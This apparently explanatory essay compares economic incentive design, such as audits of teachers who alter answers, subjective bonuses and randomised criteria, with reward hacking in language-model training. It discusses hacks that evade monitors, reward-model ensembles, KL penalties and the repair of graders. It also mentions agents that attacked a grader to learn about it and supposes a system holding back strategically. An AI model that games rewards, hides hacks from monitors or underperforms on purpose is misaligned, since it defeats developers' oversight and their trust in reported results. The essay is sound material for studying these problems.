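An inspector who counts every altered answer can remove the reward for altering answers, but checking everything is expensive. Random audits are cheaper, because a larger penalty can make up for a lower chance of detection. Suppose a teacher gains 1 for each answer she alters. If the authority audits one class in 20 and fines her 20 for each altered answer it finds, she gains nothing on average.

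A large fine may be more than a teacher can pay, and it also punishes teachers whom the audit wrongly accuses. If 4% of teachers cheat, and an audit catches half of them but also accuses 2% of honest teachers, nearly half of the accused will be innocent. A second check, such as Chicago's retest, is therefore worth its cost before anyone loses a job.

In machine learning, a developer can use a monitor as the auditor and take away the reward whenever it detects a hack. Training then makes those hacks rarer, but any hack the monitor misses still earns the full reward and can become more common. This weakness is serious because the monitors missed much of the cheating on ImpossibleBench's software projects. A falling rate of detected hacks may mean that the system has stopped hacking or that it now hacks in ways the monitor cannot detect.

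### Bonuses that depend on judgement

Supervisors often know things about a worker's contribution that no formula captures, such as whether she helps colleagues. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, examine bonuses that depend on such judgements. A court cannot enforce these bonuses because it cannot verify the judgements, so the firm may be tempted to deny that a worker earned hers. The working-paper version (1993) sets out when the worker can trust the firm to pay.

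Suppose a worker who makes effort a has a probability a of contributing something worth 1, and the effort costs her 3a². If the firm promises a bonus b for a contribution, she chooses a = b/6. She could earn 0.02 elsewhere, so the firm's average profit per period, with her salary as low as she will accept, is

V(b) = b/6 − b²/12 − 0.02.

The firm's profit per period from the worker, V(b), is highest at b = 1, where it equals 0.063. If the firm breaks its promise to pay the bonus, it saves b once but loses all future profit from her, because she never trusts it again. At an interest rate of i per period, that future profit is worth V(b)/i today, so the firm keeps its promise only if V(b) is at least ib. At 5%, she can trust the firm to pay the full bonus of 1. At 7%, the largest bonus she can trust it to pay is 0.89, and at 10% she cannot trust it to pay any bonus.

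Adding an objective measure can destroy this trust. If the firm can still profit by paying on the measure alone, it has less to lose from breaking its promise. Here a measure's distortion is the variance, from case to case, in how much effort raises it. This variance was 1 in the earlier example of extra help for pupils. At an interest rate of 8%, the firm cannot credibly promise any subjective bonus if the variance is below 0.92.

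With a worse measure, the two kinds of bonus can support each other. At an interest rate of 9% and a variance of 4, the firm cannot make a profit by paying only on the measure, and the worker would not believe a promise to pay only a subjective bonus. But the firm can combine a subjective bonus of 0.56 with an objective one of 0.09. The small objective bonus raises the profit from the relationship just enough to make the firm's promise credible.

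The evidence comes from company histories. At Lincoln Electric, an American maker of welding equipment, workers received about half their pay from piece rates and half from a year-end bonus based on supervisors' ratings. Pay and productivity were both about twice the industry average or more. Workers also signed what they made and corrected faults in their own time. At IBM, as the company's prospects worsened around 1990, employees stopped believing its promise of lifetime employment, and it began relying more on measured results. Baker and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so they are weak evidence for it.

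A broken promise has no direct counterpart in ordinary reinforcement learning, because the algorithm applies the reward automatically and the developer owes the system nothing. But a biased judge is a problem in both settings.

### Several judges

A worker who knows what her supervisor likes can do more of it whether or not it helps the firm. Similarly, a machine learning system may write long answers because its reward model scores them too highly. Baker and colleagues suggest using several evaluators with different biases, as universities do when a committee decides on a professor's promotion. The university can also keep the members' names secret, so the candidate does not know whose tastes to satisfy.

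Developers can combine several reward models in the same way. If each model's error has variance v, and the correlation between any two errors is c, the error in the average of n models has variance

v[c + (1 − c)/n].

Averaging the scores of five reward models cuts the variance of the error by 80% if their errors are independent, but by only 40% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, half the variance would remain however many models were averaged. Models trained on the same human choices are likely to share errors, such as overrating long responses, and optimisation can still exploit those. Using the lowest score instead of the average protects against one model scoring a bad response too high, but it may also reject good responses that one model scores too low.

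*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) cites earlier research in which combining reward models reduced reward hacking. Combining models takes more compute, because every model has to score every response. The paper treats better reward models and limits on training as complementary.

### Keeping the criteria uncertain

Students who do not know what an exam will cover have a reason to study the whole syllabus. Jeremy Bentham made this argument for civil service exams in 1830. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) models when withholding this kind of information works.

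Suppose a school authority wants a teacher to teach both maths and reading. She finds one of them easier to teach, but the authority does not know which. Each unit of effort on the harder subject is λ times as burdensome for her as a unit on the easier one. If the authority pays her the same for both subjects, she teaches only the easier one.

A teacher who finds reading λ times as hard to teach as the other subject will teach both only if reading pays exactly λ times as much. But a contract that pays more for reading also attracts teachers who find reading easier, and they would teach only reading. Ederer and colleagues prove that no set of published linear contracts can get both types of teacher to teach both subjects.

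Now suppose the authority announces that a coin toss, after the tests, will decide which subject counts, and that it will pay β per unit of results in that subject. If she puts d more units of effort into the easier subject, she earns βd less when the harder one counts. With a constant aversion to risk r, an extra dollar is then worth e^(rβd) times as much to her. She stops favouring the easier subject when this exactly offsets the extra cost of the harder one, so that e^(rβd) = λ, or

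d = (log λ)/(rβ).

The table shows her choices for λ = 1.2 and β = 2.2. The last column is how much the authority must pay her to accept the risk of the coin toss.

| Aversion to risk, r | Effort on the easier subject | Effort on the harder subject | Cost of the coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.041 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.001 |

A more cautious teacher needs less compensation, because she protects herself by teaching both subjects. But noisy tests make the method more expensive. Without a coin toss, the authority could get the same total effort by paying only 1 per unit on each subject. If the errors in the two tests are independent, the coin toss multiplies the variance they add to her pay by about 2.4. The authority can reduce this risk by also paying a little for the subject the toss doesn't pick, but this makes her teaching less balanced.

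Published criteria are better in any of these cases:

- The authority knows which subject the teacher finds easier, so it can simply pay more for the other.
- She finds the subjects equally easy and is willing to divide her time as the authority asks.
- She cares too little about risk. In the example, she teaches only the easier subject if r is below about 0.08.
- The authority gains less from balanced teaching than the teacher saves by specialising.

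Random criteria work best when the teacher only slightly prefers one subject, when she is very cautious and the tests are accurate, or when the errors in the two tests rise and fall together. These conclusions assume linear pay. With complicated enough contracts, the authority could do better without randomising the criteria.

Ederer and colleagues support the theory with calculations and examples rather than an experiment. In one example, *U.S. News* published the weight of each criterion in its ranking of American law schools. Some schools admitted fewer full-time students to raise their median entrance scores, or created jobs for their own graduates. This shows that publishing criteria encourages gaming, but not that secrecy would have stopped it. Uncertain weights also don't discourage an action that raises every measure, such as altering the answers in both subjects.

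Random weights would not have this effect in ordinary reinforcement learning, which maximises average reward and so makes a system indifferent to risk. If a developer tossed a coin before each run to decide whether to reward accuracy or clarity, the best policy would be the same as if each always had half the weight. Hiding the grader can still help, because a system cannot tailor its answer to a test it knows nothing about. But secrecy also makes information about the grader valuable, as it did for the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

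### Limiting how far training moves the system

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the KL divergence between the new policy and a reference model, usually the version before reinforcement learning. Let α be the weight of the reward relative to this penalty. The best policy then gives each response a probability proportional to

(original probability) × e^(αR),

where R is its reward. If two responses start out equally likely and one scores 1 point more, it becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other at α = 1 and 20 times as likely at α = 3. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a response to which the original model gives zero probability stays impossible.

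The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual calculation. A program compares the probabilities that the two models assign to each successive piece of text, and penalises the system for the difference between the logarithms of those probabilities. The reward model's score usually comes only at the end of the response.

The KL penalty takes the place of the teacher's cost of effort. Her effort is a real burden, so an authority that asks for less of it saves something, but moving away from the original model does no harm in itself and may be what the developer wants. The penalty restrains useful changes along with harmful ones.

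*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge", because it limits the damage a bad reward can do without correcting the reward. The paper cites two teams that trained models to reason without the penalty in 2025. One team scored answers with fixed rules instead of a learned reward model, which probably left fewer errors for the model to exploit.

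A KL penalty still helps when the reward comes from a learned model. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), training with the penalty raised the quality score of a 0.5-billion-parameter model from 12.8% to 16.9%, and that of a 3-billion-parameter model from 26.3% to 52.8%. Training without any such limit usually brought only a modest improvement.

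Gradient regularisation, which steers training away from policies whose reward changes sharply with small changes in the parameters, generally did better than the KL penalty. Its advantage was largest when the reward model was weak. With the strongest reward model, periodically updating the reference model worked slightly better. The researchers tuned the strength of each method separately for each model size, so the comparison does not simply reflect a badly tuned KL penalty.

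### Reward design as a leader–follower game

The KL penalty also preserves the original model's habits, including unwanted ones. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, therefore ask whether a developer should give the system a reward other than the one that describes what users want. They treat this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower chooses its best response. The developer chooses a reward, and the system then adopts the best policy for that reward under the KL penalty.

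In one example, a model answers a political question with a left-leaning response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning response at 1 and the neutral one at 2. If the developer uses those values as rewards with α = 1, the neutral response becomes only 23% likely. With rewards of 0 and 3, it becomes 69% likely. But when there are only two responses, this change has the same effect as keeping the user's values and raising α to 3.

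The main theorem covers any number of responses. If rewards must lie between 0 and some maximum, the best reward gives the maximum to every response whose value is above a threshold and nothing to those below it. The threshold equals the average value the system achieves with this reward.

Suppose a model gives responses worth 0, 1 and 2 to the user with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and α is 1. The table compares several rewards.

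| Rewards for the three responses | Average value to the user | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 (the true values) | 1.10 | 0.26 |
| 0, 1.5, 3 | 1.35 | 0.57 |
| 0, 0, 3 (the threshold rule) | 1.52 | 1.00 |
| 0, 2.11, 4.22 | 1.59 | 1.00 |

The threshold rule is best if no reward may exceed 3. But the rewards in the last row, which are the true values multiplied by 2.11, produce a higher average value at the same KL divergence. For any given KL divergence from the original model, some multiple of the true values produces the highest possible average value. The threshold rule is therefore useful if large rewards themselves cause hacking, but not if distance from the original model causes it.

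Wang and colleagues tested a smoothed version of the rule by steering models as they generated text, without retraining them. It achieved the highest average reward in every setting they tested, but the same reward model both guided and scored the responses. They also had GPT-4 compare responses to 300 prompts, and it rated those guided by the smoothed rule at least as good as those guided by the original reward in about 67% of cases. That figure includes ties, so if a third of the comparisons were ties, the two methods won about equally often.

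A school authority setting a teacher's contract also moves first and has to predict her response. But if it exaggerates the reward for good results, it has to pay her more. A developer pays nothing directly for exaggerating an agent's reward, so only the risk of reward hacking limits how much the developer should exaggerate.

### Held-out tests and repaired graders

A held-out test is one the system neither sees nor trains on. A program that returns only the expected results for the visible tests will fail on new inputs. The Kenyan exam that did not count towards teachers' prizes served the same purpose, and showed that the gains were narrow.

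Some of the gradient regularisation experiments show why developers need such a check. Models trained on school maths problems earned part of their reward for correct formatting. Without any limit on training, they concentrated on formatting and gave fewer correct answers on test questions. A developer who looked only at the total reward could have missed this.

A held-out test loses its value if the developer uses it too often. Suppose a developer trains 20 equally good versions of a system and releases the one with the best held-out score. If the random variation in each score has a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner will appear, on average, about 3.7 points better than it is. The developer then needs a fresh test to find out how good the system is.

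When a test reveals a hack, the developer can fix the grader. In the simplified boat race, finishing earned 10 points and circling earned 12. Suppose the developer reduces the reward for circling to 8 while the system still finishes the race 90% of the time. The average reward is then 9.8 points. Finishing earns more than that, so each update makes it more likely.

Correcting the reward may achieve nothing if it is done late. A system that always circles never discovers that finishing now earns more, so the developer may have to show it how to finish or go back to an earlier version of the system. Giving the system permission to hack leaves the flawed grader in place and is meant only to stop the hacking from spreading to other misbehaviour.

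Developers can also use people's judgements to correct an existing reward instead of replacing it, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proposes. Either method removes only the flaws that someone has found. A more capable system may find others, so developers have to keep checking.

Repeatedly changing the measure can also lead people to hold back. Workers who expect their employer to cut the piece rate once they speed up have a reason to work slowly. Lincoln Electric promised to change its rates only after important technological innovations, but its workers still had to trust it to keep that promise. A system in training does not normally hold back in this way, because each update depends on the reward it has just received. However, a system that could predict how its developers would respond to its results might have a reason to hold back.
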